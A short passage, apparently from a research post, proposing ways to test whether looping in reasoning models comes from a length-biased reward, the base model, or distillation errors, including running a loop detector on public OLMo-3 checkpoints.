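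The researchers would also have to adjust the counts for length, for instance by reporting loops per 10,000 tokens at each checkpoint. They could also have all the models, including the untouched base model and the teacher, continue the same half-finished traces at several temperatures. If the base model looped as often as the others from the same point, the reward would not be needed to explain the loops. If loops per token increased only in the run with the length bias, that would be good evidence that the bias causes them. If loops appeared mainly in the student and not in its teacher, errors in learning would be the better explanation.

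Some of this requires no new training, because checkpoints from OLMo-3's pretraining, mid-training and reinforcement learning are already public. Kou and colleagues have sampled answers from them. Running a loop detector on those answers would show whether loops first appeared with the word "wait" during mid-training, were there earlier, or increased only once reinforcement learning began.
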